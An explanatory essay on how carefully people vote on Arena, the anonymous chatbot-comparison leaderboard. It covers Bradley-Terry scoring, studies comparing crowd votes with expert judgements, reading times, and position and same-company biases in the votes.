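# How carefully people vote in anonymous chatbot comparisons

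## How a vote is cast and counted

Arena is a public website where people compare AI chatbots. A visitor types a question, two unnamed chatbots answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena uses the votes to rank the models, which are the trained AI systems behind the chatbots. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build these models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, turned into a company in 2025 and took its present name in January 2026. Other sites use the same design, including one for Chinese speakers.

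Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes and over 10 million visitors a month in *$100M in eight months* in mid-2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses the ranking, and that labs and other businesses pay Arena for evaluations that draw on the same kind of human feedback. By October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

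The site relies on the judgement of unsupervised volunteers, partly because the usual tests of AI models have weaknesses. Most are fixed lists of questions with known answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the site's method, points out that these questions can leak into the data that companies train on, and that many things people want from a chatbot have no single right answer. Asking the public to mark answers out of ten would not have worked well either, because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one marking scheme. Choosing the better of two answers avoids that problem, but voters still have to read both, and it is unclear how carefully they do.

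### One battle, from prompt to vote

Each comparison, called a battle, starts when a user types a prompt. Arena doesn't set the questions, so the prompt can be a tax problem, a request for a poem or a broken piece of code. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without naming the models. Arena's *How It Works* gives voters one line of guidance: "Dig into the responses and decide which answer best fits your needs." The standard is the voter's own needs, so accuracy matters only as far as the voter wants it.

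The voter then chooses the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Voters who can't decide can keep chatting with the same two models before choosing, but few did in the early data. The 243,329 conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns (a turn is one prompt and the replies to it), so roughly 70% or more ended after a single exchange. Replies averaged 269 tokens (word fragments), or about 200 words, so a typical voter had about 400 words to read before choosing.

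Right after the vote, the site reveals the two models' names and draws a new pair for the next prompt. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count toward the ranking. Users can also pick two models by name and compare them, but those votes do not count. A person may vote any number of times.

Voters get free use of some of the best models in the world, several of which are expensive to run, but Arena doesn't pay them for their votes. They see the answers before voting and the models' names afterward, and they receive exactly the same things whether they read every line or glance at the screen. Arena's instructions, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, include no minimum reading time, no box for a reason and no request to check any fact.

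Arena regards the lack of payment as a strength. In a 2025 post under its old name, LMArena, the company argued that its votes are of high quality because they come from genuine interest, and told users there was "no pressure to vote if you're unsure". The argument has some merit. A paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's question and has a reason to hurry on to the next one. An Arena voter wrote the question, presumably knows what it was for, and can leave without voting. But voters who want a good answer may still be unable to judge one, and the invitation to abstain doesn't help when they miss an error, because they don't feel unsure.

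The argument is also weaker for one newer group of voters. Many visitors come only to chat with a single model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has converted 10% of these chats into battles since March 2026 and has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. These users see a skip option, and Arena discards the skips, so every remaining vote is for left or right. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder than other users' prompts and to involve more coding. Their votes should therefore be more informative, provided that people who didn't come to compare models read both long answers.

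### From votes to scores

Before counting, Arena filters out some votes, for example those from conversations in which the user tried to make a model give its name. For the ranking, what survives of each battle is little more than which two models met and which one won. To these results Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives each AI model one score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

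P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the formula gives one half. As A's lead grows, the exponential shrinks toward zero and A's chance of winning approaches 1. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With those scores, each model's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, once Arena has weighted the battles so that frequently shown pairs do not dominate. The site originally used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry scores because they are better for statistical estimation.

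The published Arena score converts these numbers to a chess-like scale, on which one unit in the formula equals about 174 points. Dividing a gap in points by 174 converts it back to the formula's units. A 100-point lead is about 0.576 units, which gives a win rate of 1/(1 + exp(−0.576)), or about 0.64. The stronger model should therefore win about 64 battles in 100, leaving ties aside.

The real gaps are mostly much smaller. On 22 November 2026 the text ranking from Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place on 1,527 points. The formula gives these win rates for it:

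| Opponent | Opponent's score | Lead in points | Predicted wins in 100 battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,507 | 20 | 53 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 55 |
| Granite 4.1 8B (a small, cheap model) | 1,305 | 222 | 78 |

When the first and second models meet, voters split almost evenly. If one voter in a hundred switched from the leader's answer to the runner-up's, the leader would lose its advantage in those battles. In battles against the small model, a fair amount of careless voting could occur without changing the order. Voter care therefore matters more at the top of the ranking, which is the part that makes the news.

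Collecting many votes reduces the random error in a model's score. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically gets more, before it appears on the ranking. A thousand battles against an evenly matched opponent are enough to estimate a win rate to within about three percentage points either way, or about 20 points on the Arena scale, and further votes narrow that range. But if many voters share a habit, such as favoring answers that look thorough, more votes will make the score more precise without removing the habit's effect on it.

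Some votes also affect the scores more than others. In the fitting, a vote moves the gap between two scores in proportion to how surprising it is. The formula gives Granite a 22% chance of beating Gemini 4 Carbon, so a vote for Granite counts for 0.78 and a vote for Gemini counts for 0.22. About three and a half votes for Gemini therefore balance one for Granite. The calculation is the same whether the surprising vote came from an expert who caught the stronger model in a mistake or from someone who hit the wrong button.

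*Human level representation?*, a forum post by ehalit, quotes an early version of the rating code, from the Elo period, that gave each model half a win whether the voter chose a tie or "both are bad". A vote that two answers were equally excellent therefore had the same effect on the scores as a vote that both were useless. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a draw may reflect how hard the question was and need not mean, as is usually assumed, that the two models are equally good.

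### Why a vote may not track quality

Suppose a user asks for the monthly payment on a five-year loan of $10,000 at 6% interest. The answer on the left gives the correct figure, $193.33, in one sentence. The answer on the right gives $216.67 because it charges interest on the full $10,000 for all five years, as if the borrower never repaid any of it. It also has headings, a neat repayment table and a paragraph of advice. Three people each vote for the answer on the right.

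One voter sees a short reply and a long one, assumes the long one is more thorough, and votes for it. This is a careless vote, because the voter did not read well enough to compare the answers. Another voter reads every word of both but does not know the formula for loan repayments and has no calculator to hand. Both figures look plausible, so this voter chooses the answer with the professional-looking table. The answers were uncheckable for this person, and closer reading would not have helped. The last voter works out the payment and knows that the answer on the left is correct, but prefers the one on the right because they wanted to see how to lay out a repayment table and can easily replace the wrong figure.

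These votes call for different remedies, and one kind may call for none. A site could slow careless voters down, or discard their votes if it could identify them. People who cannot check an answer need a tool, a source or more knowledge, and telling them to take care does not help. The vote of the person who checked and preferred the table is arguably a success, because Arena asks voters which answer best fits their needs and this person answered truthfully. That vote fails to reflect quality only if quality means getting the sum right. Often there is no correct answer at all. Careful readers would disagree about which of two competent poems is better, so a sincere vote for either is arbitrary in the sense that another careful reader could just as well have chosen the other.

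Careless votes, uninformed votes and differences in taste also affect a ranking in different ways. If careless voters click at random, they pull every matchup toward an even split, which narrows the gap between strong and weak models. If they go by something visible at a glance, such as length or bold type, they favour the models that produce more of it. People who cannot check an answer may favour mistakes that are confident and well presented, which is worrying because companies use these votes to improve their models. Differences in taste do less harm when the voters resemble the people who will rely on the ranking. Otherwise, the ranking reflects the preferences of people unlike its users.

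Yet all three people in the loan example leave the same entry, which records the prompt, the two models and a preference for the right-hand answer. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for whether the voter read the figure, could check it or cared about it, so the three votes shift the scores by the same amount. Arena does add terms to the calculation. Style control, for instance, adjusts for length and formatting. In the battles made from ordinary chats, Arena also found an advantage for models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies, and it corrected for that. Such corrections depend on things Arena can measure or look up, such as the length of an answer or who made a model, and it can't measure whether the voter read as far as the second paragraph.

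In the early data, most people had cast too few votes for their past record to show whether they voted carelessly. The votes that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024 came from 90,051 users, who cast fewer than three votes each on average. A longer record might help, since someone who votes carelessly once probably does it often. But disagreement with the majority does not prove carelessness, because the one person who spotted an error will also disagree with the majority.

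The votes alone cannot show how carefully people voted. The most direct way to find out is to get a second verdict on the same two answers from someone who has certainly read them.

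## Crowd votes compared with careful readers' judgements

Two groups have published checks of Arena votes, and their results seem to contradict each other. In March 2024 the Berkeley researchers who ran the site reported that careful readers agreed with its voters in 73% to 83% of battles, and concluded that the votes were of decent quality. Surge AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, later reviewed 500 votes, disagreed with 52% of them, and concluded that the voters were "not even trying".

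### The Berkeley test

Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of past battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, faced one of two weaker models, Meta's small Llama-2-13B or OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The sample apparently contained 160 battles for each pairing. Two experts then judged the same answers blind. They were Berkeley graduate students, not specialists in the users' topics, but the researchers told them to check the facts carefully with a search engine and other outside sources. They took three to five minutes per battle on average.

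The researchers then counted how often each pair of judges had reached the same verdict:

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Voters and expert 1 | Voters and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

In the Llama battles, the experts agreed with each other much more often than the voters agreed with either expert. This was not true in the GPT-3.5 battles, where the second expert agreed with the voters more often than with the first expert.

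The disagreement between experts in the last column limits how closely voters could be expected to match them. Two people who spend four minutes on each battle still differ on one battle in five, so a perfectly careful voter would probably differ from each of them about as often. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to questions with no single right answer. One user, for example, pasted in a multiple-choice biology question about the two forms that plants alternate between. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama gave the same option and explained it at some length. The short answer might suit someone filling in a worksheet, but someone revising for an exam might prefer the explanation.

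The researchers put the remaining gap at 5 to 10 percentage points and attributed it mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, but they did not publish a count of those errors. Their range doesn't fit either pairing well, since voters fell short of the experts by 14.5 points in the Llama battles and 1 point in the GPT-3.5 battles. The comparison also doesn't show whether voters missed errors through carelessness or because they could not check the answers.

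Whatever their cause, these mistakes did not change which model won more battles. Voters chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama in 81.2% of battles, while the experts chose it in 89.4% and 86.9%. Against GPT-3.5, it won 76.3% of battles with the voters and 82.5% and 89.4% with the experts. On the Arena scale, the voters' choices imply leads of about 250 points over Llama and 200 over GPT-3.5, while the experts' choices imply leads of about 350 and 315. GPT-4-Turbo's lead therefore looked roughly 30% smaller in the voters' choices than in the experts'.

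### Estimating the share of random votes

Chiang and colleagues did not estimate how many of the votes were careless, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a share r of the votes are coin flips, and that all the other votes match an expert's verdict as often as the two experts match each other. Let E be the agreement rate between the experts, and A the average agreement rate between voters and experts. A coin flip matches an expert half the time, so:

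A = (1 − r) × E + r × 0.5

Solving for r gives:

r = (E − A) / (E − 0.5)

In the Llama battles, E is 0.898 and A is 0.753, so r is 0.145 divided by 0.398, or about 36%. In the GPT-3.5 battles, E is 0.794 and A is 0.7845, so r is about 3%.

The small sample is a more likely explanation for the twelvefold difference in estimated carelessness than a real difference in how carefully people voted. Voters in both sets of battles used the same site and didn't know which models they were judging. With 160 battles, an agreement rate near 80% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the formula magnifies such errors. A rough calculation puts the Llama estimate between about 20% and 55%, and the GPT-3.5 estimate between zero and about 30%.

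Win rates can be used to check these estimates, because coin flips would also pull GPT-4-Turbo's win rate toward 50%. The same formula works with win rates in place of agreement rates if careful voters would have chosen GPT-4-Turbo as often as the experts did. This gives about 18% for the Llama battles and 27% for the GPT-3.5 battles, reversing the order of the first two estimates. When the two sets of battles are pooled, both methods give about 22%. The close match may be partly luck, and the margin of error runs from roughly 5% to 40%, but about a fifth is a more reasonable reading of this test than either 36% or 3%.

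If a fifth of votes were coin flips, only about one vote in ten would differ from a careful voter's choice, because half of the coin flips would match that choice by chance.

Ties complicate the calculation, because Chiang and colleagues do not say how they counted votes for a tie or "both are bad" when they measured agreement. If careless voters pick at random among all four buttons, they match an expert about a quarter of the time, and the Llama estimate falls from 36% to 22%. If the researchers dropped the ties, they removed many of the battles that were hardest to judge, which would have raised every agreement rate in the table.

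A more serious problem is that careless voters may judge answers by appearance instead of choosing at random. GPT-4-Turbo probably wrote the more polished answer in most of these battles, and the experts usually preferred its answers, so someone who always voted for the more polished answer would agree with the experts most of the time.

The published win rates can be used to estimate roughly how often voters and experts would agree just because both tend to prefer the stronger model. Voters chose GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of the Llama battles, and the first expert chose it in 89.4%. If their choices in individual battles had been unrelated, both would have picked GPT-4-Turbo in about 73% of battles (0.812 × 0.894) and Llama in about 2% (0.188 × 0.106), giving a baseline agreement of about 75%. They agreed in 72.8% of battles, so the voters matched this expert no better than if the two had only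 shared a preference for the stronger model. In the other three comparisons between voters and experts, agreement was between 5 and 12 points above the baseline. These baselines are approximate because they count every battle that GPT-4-Turbo failed to win as a win for its opponent.

In the Llama battles, the experts agreed with each other about 11 points more often than their win rates alone would produce, which suggests that they were responding to the same things in the answers. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the difference was only about 4 points. The estimate that 3% of votes in those battles were random is therefore weak evidence that people voted carefully. The voters nearly matched the experts' agreement rate partly because the experts agreed so little on individual battles.

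### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

In its review, a post titled *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, Surge describes two of the votes and blames the ranking for rewarding long, confident and heavily formatted answers.

In one battle, the user asked about a line Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. The losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz, while the winning answer placed it at her first sight of the Emerald City, later in the film. In the other battle, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the losing answer correctly explained the difference. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches and the round one about 64, so a cook who followed the winning answer would have nearly twice as much batter as the round pan should hold.

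Both errors were easy to check. A commenter in *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a January 2026 forum thread about Surge's post, pointed out that anybody could check the film answer by watching the first half hour of the film, and the cake-pan answer with some craft paper. A voter could also have pictured the round pan fitting inside the rectangular one with four inches to spare. The examples are good evidence that some people vote for answers with plain mistakes. Surge's explanation that the cake-pan voter chose the answer because it "looked more confident" is a guess, because Arena doesn't ask voters for their reasons.

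Two examples also can't establish how common such votes are. For that, Surge relies on the 52%, but it gives little of the information needed to interpret the figure. It doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, which models wrote the answers or when people cast the votes. Nor does it say who reviewed the votes, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, whether a second reviewer would have agreed with them, or whether they judged accuracy alone or overall usefulness.

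The treatment of ties could matter most. If the voters and reviewers had always picked a winner, coin flips would have produced about 50% disagreement, so a rate of 52% would mean that the votes were unrelated to quality as Surge judged it. That is hard to reconcile with a ranking in which small, cheap models score hundreds of points below the leading ones, or with the Berkeley test, in which voters and experts clearly preferred the same model.

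Surge's figure is much less surprising if ties counted. Suppose voters and reviewers each called 30% of battles a tie, independently of each other, and chose the same winner in 75% of the battles where both picked one. They would both call a tie in 9% of battles, choose the same winner in about 37%, and disagree in the remaining 54%. Arena's users do sometimes call ties that often. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of Arena's section for chatbots that search the web, reports ties in 31% of 315 battles between a model without web access and models with it. Real voters and reviewers would probably agree on ties more often than by chance, which would lower the 54% somewhat. Even so, voters about as careful as those in the Berkeley test could produce a figure close to Surge's.

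Surge also has a commercial interest in the result. Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), a podcast episode, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the company's customers for data and evaluation. In it, Chen calls optimizing for Arena "basically optimizing for clickbait". Surge sells the work of people it presents as experts, so it benefits if AI developers lose faith in Arena's volunteers. A commenter in jumploops's thread made the same point. The Berkeley researchers also had an interest, since they were checking the quality of their own site. But they described their procedure and published agreement rates for each expert, so outsiders can find the weak points in their test, while Surge's post gives them much less to examine.

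Arena does not appear to have published a reply to Surge, though it has answered other criticism in detail. LMArena's *our response* addressed recommendations about how the company handles unreleased and retired models, and set out planned policy changes. Its general position on votes would partly answer Surge. LMArena has called human preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex", which implies that a reviewer who disagrees with a vote has not shown that the vote was bad. That defense works for two competent poems, or for the short and long answers to the biology question, but not for the cake pans, because anyone planning to bake would need a correct answer.

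### Why the two results are hard to compare

The Berkeley test used battles between a leading model and two much weaker ones, so one answer was often clearly better. Surge took its votes "from the leaderboard", where battles between closely matched models are common. Even careful readers often disagree about which of two nearly equal answers is better. Agreement would therefore fall as the models drew closer together, even if voters read just as carefully. The Berkeley battles also date from January 2024 or earlier. Newer models write longer answers and make fewer obvious mistakes, so a voter today may need more time and knowledge to find the error that should decide a battle.

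The two groups also differed in whether they accounted for taste. The Berkeley researchers used a second expert, whose disagreements with the first gave some idea of how many battles could reasonably go either way. Surge published no such comparison and, in a heading, called 52% of the votes "wrong". A second Surge reviewer might have disagreed with the first on a fifth of the battles or more, and by Surge's reasoning the second reviewer's verdicts on those battles would be wrong too.

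In some subjects, experts disagree so often that a test of this kind would be nearly useless. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), for example, specialists comparing AI-written research ideas agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time.

### Later tests and the problem of taste

In 2025, Miroyan and colleagues, who included two of Arena's founders, had three experts judge 100 battles from the search section to check that users were not voting at random. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. With at most 100 votes, the margin of error is at least nine points either way, but even the bottom of that range is probably above 50%.

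That rules out a crowd that votes entirely at random, but we can't tell from it how many votes were random, because the answer depends on how often careful readers of these battles would agree with each other. The formula gives 40% random votes if they would agree 80% of the time, but only 10% if they would agree 70% of the time.

Miroyan and colleagues also raise an objection to every test that uses outside judges. Only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. Someone who asks for a good laptop may be buying it for a child, and may reject the answer an expert would choose if it recommends an expensive machine. When the two disagree, the expert may have misunderstood the request. The objection is strongest for recommendations, advice and creative writing, and weaker for simple factual questions, which made up about a fifth of the prompts in the search section.

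*SciArena* (2025) separates mistakes from differences in taste more directly. SciArena is another voting site, built on Arena's model, where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and compare two answers with citations. Three members of the project reviewed 150 votes from its users, 50 each. They had to set aside 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough to judge. They sorted the other 133 into three groups:

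| Reviewer's verdict on the vote | Number of votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly reasonable | 98 | 73.7% |
| Acceptable, but another choice would be too | 23 | 17.3% |
| Wrong, in that most reviewers would disagree | 12 | 9.0% |

A reviewer who had to pick one winner in each battle might have disagreed with many of the 23 debatable votes as well as the 12 wrong ones. The disagreement rate for the same votes could then have been from 9% to 26%, depending on how many of the debatable ones the reviewer rejected. The low error rate does not carry over to Arena, because SciArena's voters came from the research community and were asking about scientific literature. The reviewers also worked for the project and knew how each person had voted, which may have made them more forgiving.

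The project also checked votes from the 102 researchers it had recruited and trained for its launch. A second expert from a similar field judged 400 of their battles and agreed with the first in 82% of cases. Researchers who judged their own battles again at least two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time. If inattention had caused most of the disagreement between experts, they should have contradicted their own earlier votes much more often. Most of the disagreement seems to have come from stable differences in what they valued or knew, although some researchers may have remembered their first verdict. A careful voter on Arena would presumably differ from a careful reviewer for the same reasons, and a review like Surge's would count many of those differences as errors.

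*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) repeated the Berkeley design with animations in which AI models had tried to depict a moving figure using a few points of light. Two experts re-judged 150 battles. They agreed with each other about 95% of the time, and with the voters 84% to 89% of the time. Applying the formula to the middle of that range gives an estimate of about 20% random votes, close to the pooled estimate from the Berkeley test. The samples are small and the two studies had different voters, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But these voters had no long answers to read or facts to look up, and they still agreed with the experts about nine percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Some of the shortfall in agreement on Arena may likewise come from hasty clicks or inattention, which shorter answers and better fact-checking would not fix.

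## Voting speed and the answer shown first

Surge AI blames the bad votes it found on haste. It claims that Arena's visitors "spend two seconds skimming, then click their favorite", and that nobody can check facts that quickly. At an ordinary reading speed, two seconds is enough for about eight words. Surge gives no timings for this figure and may have been exaggerating, but part of its case against the voters depends on them voting roughly that fast.

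### What timing data exist

Zhao, Rush and Goyal noted in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) that no study had looked at how an average user of a site like Arena behaves, so they could not estimate how many voters were apathetic. Nobody appears to have published such a study of Arena since.

The data Arena has released don't settle how long people read before voting. LMSYS (2023), the research group that ran the site at the time, published 33,000 conversations from the site's first three months, with a timestamp for each vote. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also uses timestamps from Arena's vote data. But a single timestamp can't show reading time without a record of when the answers appeared. LMArena (2025) later released 140,000 votes, and the main fields it lists include the full conversation, the winner and the type of prompt, but no reading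 or decision time.

The time between two votes by the same person would at least give an upper limit on reading time, since it also includes typing the next prompt and waiting for the answers. This method works only for people who vote more than once. Arena could probably measure reading time directly, because its software displays the answers and records the click. Until it publishes such figures, the two-second claim remains a guess about Arena's chat votes.

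### How long a full reading takes

The time voters would need to read a battle is easier to estimate. An average battle in the early data from Chiang and colleagues has about 400 words, which take about 1.7 minutes to read at 238 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult reading English silently.

Recent models vary a good deal in how much they write. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) compared eight models on 28 set topics, running each model five times per topic. With no limit on length, the averages ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. These were not Arena prompts, so the resulting reading times are only a rough guide:

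| Two answers | Words to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in the January 2024 data | 400 | 1.7 minutes |
| Both as long as Grok 4's | 362 | 1.5 minutes |
| One like Grok 4's, one like Kimi K3's | 622 | 2.6 minutes |
| Both as long as Kimi K3's | 882 | 3.7 minutes |

None of these times includes fact-checking. The Berkeley experts, who did check facts, took three to five minutes per battle, and the answers they judged came from an earlier period when answers were shorter.

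Measured reading times are similar. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that ask users to clarify their requests, participants spent an average of 80.7 seconds reviewing one answer before opening the questions about it, or 55.0 seconds if they had answered clarifying questions beforehand. At those rates, reviewing two answers would take about 1.8 to 2.7 minutes. Experiment participants who expect questions about an answer probably read it more closely than volunteers do.

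Someone who votes after ten seconds has therefore not read two ordinary answers in full, but the vote can still be a good one. One model might refuse a request for a chicken recipe, or a program the user asked for might break off halfway through a line of code. The user can reject that answer at a glance and has no reason to read further if the other one looks usable. A user can vote just as quickly on a question with a known one-word answer.

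Answers also usually appear on the screen bit by bit, so a person can read along and vote a moment after the last word. A slow vote is not strong evidence of careful reading either, since the voter may have left the page open while doing something else. Speed would be most informative when both answers are long, competent and similar in quality. Anyone who chooses between two such answers in two seconds has almost certainly not read enough to compare them.

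### Timed votes in a code editor

Researchers have timed votes on a related project. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a code editor add-on they built with several of the people behind Arena, including Angelopoulos. As a programmer types, the add-on shows two suggested continuations from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top suggestion and counts as a vote for it, while Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one. A programmer who likes neither can keep typing. Over three months, the project collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users.

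The median vote came 7 seconds after the suggestions appeared. Chi and colleagues took this as a sign that users did not accept everything immediately and had considered both suggestions. But users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time, which makes it doubtful that they had considered both. The add-on put the two models in random order, so better code cannot explain this preference.

We can roughly estimate how many votes the position decided by assuming that some users always take the top suggestion and the rest pick the better one, which is on top half the time. If 72% of votes are automatic, the other 28% add 14 points to the top suggestion's share, for a total of 86%. On these assumptions, only about 28% of the votes reflected a comparison between the two pieces of code.

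Chi and colleagues considered whether users were pressing Tab by reflex. The median time was 6 seconds for votes for the top suggestion and 9 seconds for the bottom one, and they argued that 6 seconds is too long for a reflex. Many users may instead have read the top suggestion, found it good enough and accepted it without studying the alternative. The timings give this some support. People who chose the bottom suggestion took longer when the two pieces of code were more alike, as one would expect if they were looking for differences, but people who chose the top one did not.

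A programmer can therefore read carefully for several seconds and still cast a vote that is weak evidence of which suggestion was better. The 7 seconds and the 86% shouldn't be taken as estimates for Arena, because its chat voters may behave differently. They have usually come to compare answers, neither voting button is easier to press than the other, and the answers are often much longer than a few lines of code.

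### Battles that interrupt a chat

When Arena began counting votes from the battles it creates from ordinary chats, it reported that voters favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. Arena did not publish the size of either effect. Users had not asked for these battles, but Arena (2026) told them in a help page, *Battles in Direct*, that one might occasionally appear and that they would return to their chat after voting.

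Arena does not explain why voters prefer the answer on the left. People in the middle of a task may read the left answer first, because English reads from left to right, and accept it if it is good enough so they can get back to the task. The choice of buttons may also matter, because with no ties counted, some people who see no difference may pick the side they read first instead of skipping the vote.

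To correct for the preference, Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. Written for the answer on the left, the formula becomes:

P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(left score − right score + b)))

In a battle that interrupts a chat, the term b stands for the advantage of being on the left. The formula for ordinary battles omits b. The computer estimates b from the votes, along with the models' scores. If b is positive, the left answer wins more than half of the interrupting battles between equally good models.

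Even without the correction, a preference for the left would not favor any particular model, provided that the site chooses the sides at random. Take b = 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration. When the two scores are equal, the formula gives the left answer a 55% chance of winning. In 1,000 battles between two equally good models, A and B, the results would look like this:

| Position of A | Battles | Wins for A | Wins for B |
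|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 500 | 275 | 225 |
| Right | 500 | 225 | 275 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The answer on the left wins 55 to 45, but the models tie. If model A had always been on the left, the same preference for that side would have given it a lead of about 35 Arena points, roughly the gap between first and fifteenth place in the November 2026 ranking.

Random placement rarely produces an exact half-and-half split. A could easily end up on the left in 530 of the 1,000 battles, which would raise its expected share of wins to 50.3% and its score by about two points. That is small compared with the margin of error for 1,000 votes, which is about 20 points, and Arena's added term removes it anyway.

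A very strong preference for one position also makes the models look more alike, even when placement is random. Chi and colleagues ranked their ten models without a term for position, and the scores ran from 0.07 down to −0.15. A gap of 0.22 means that the best model would beat the worst in only about 55 battles out of 100. To produce the 86%, the top suggestion would need an advantage of about 1.8 in the same units. Adding that advantage to the formula suggests that the best model would win about 61 battles out of 100 if position made no difference. Its share falls to 55 because it would win about 91% of battles when it is on top and only 20% when it is at the bottom. An advantage of 0.2 would shrink the gap too little to notice.

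### What an even split can hide

A preference for one side can be evidence of how people vote even if it doesn't distort the ranking. If the site places answers at random and the left one wins 55% of battles, then at least 10% of the votes went to the left answer regardless of which answer was there. The real share could be higher, because people who always favor the right would cancel out some of those who always favor the left. Some of these votes may still be careful, since a person who reads both answers closely but has no preference may click the left one if there is no tie button.

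Arena has apparently not published how votes in ordinary battles divide between the left and right answers. It called the preference in the interrupted chats "new", which suggests that it had not seen one large enough to correct before. This is weak evidence, since a company can overlook an effect that does no visible harm to its ranking.

On compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, the model listed first won 49.94% of 137,293 votes in which the user chose a winner, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026, *What Wins a Vote?*). Zilinskas and colleagues say the result is consistent with the balanced way the site's operators put the data together, so it may partly reflect that preparation. In a much smaller analysis, the left answer also won 50% of the time when models had newly written both answers (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026,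 *Worth the Wait?*).

People who compare answers for training data can instead favor the answer shown second. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favored the second response by 5.1 percentage points. They may have remembered the later response better, or stronger models may have happened to write more of the second responses.

An even split between left and right is consistent with careful reading, but voting at random or always picking the longer answer would also produce one. Votes on the French site split evenly, although its voters reacted strongly to another feature unrelated to the wording.

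In March 2026, compar:IA began storing answers to save money. If a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly either requested a fresh answer from the model or replayed a stored one. Fresh answers appeared gradually, over a median of 4.3 seconds. Replays were supposed to look similar, but because of a software flaw they typically appeared in full within 0.3 seconds.

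Replayed answers, which appeared all at once, won 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replay and a fresh answer. Chen and colleagues then looked at 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. The same texts won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once.

Voters could also attach descriptions to their votes. When a text was a replay, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Since arriving faster doesn't make a text less accurate, at least some of these voters were criticizing the content when they were reacting to something else.

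Chen and colleagues offer two explanations, which their data can't separate. People may value an answer more when they can watch what looks like work going into it. Or they may find a text easier to follow when it appears gradually, and skim one that appears all at once. The penalty was 19 points for answers averaging under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500, which would fit the second explanation. However, a test based on the expected length of the answers found no clear trend.

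The experiment covered only prompts that people had entered more than once, many as simple as asking for the capital of France. Ten prompts accounted for 62% of its answers. The effect may be smaller for an unusual question that the voter badly wants answered. It also concerns an answer that appears all at once beside one still being written, rather than differences in writing speed. Among answers that appeared gradually, those with a longer wait had no detectable advantage in the vote.

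An effect of this kind would count against the models whose answers are replayed most often, so it would not cancel out as a preference for the left-hand answer does.

### The advantage of a familiar company

The advantage for models from the same company doesn't cancel out either. Suppose somebody is chatting with a Claude model, made by Anthropic, when Arena turns the next question into a battle. Arena draws two models at random and gives both the earlier conversation. If one of them is also from Anthropic, it has an advantage on either side of the screen. Drawing the competitors at random doesn't even this out between companies, because the user may have picked the model that wrote the earlier replies, and people don't pick all companies equally often.

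The effect on the ranking depends on how unequal those choices are. Suppose two equally good models, one from company X and one from company Y, meet in 1,000 interrupted chats, 800 with X's models and 200 with Y's. If the advantage is again 0.2, X's model would win 55% of the 800 battles and 45% of the other 200, or 530 in total. That is a lead of about 21 Arena points, as large as the gap between first and fifth place in the November ranking. The lead would be smaller in the full ranking, because these battles supply only some of the votes.

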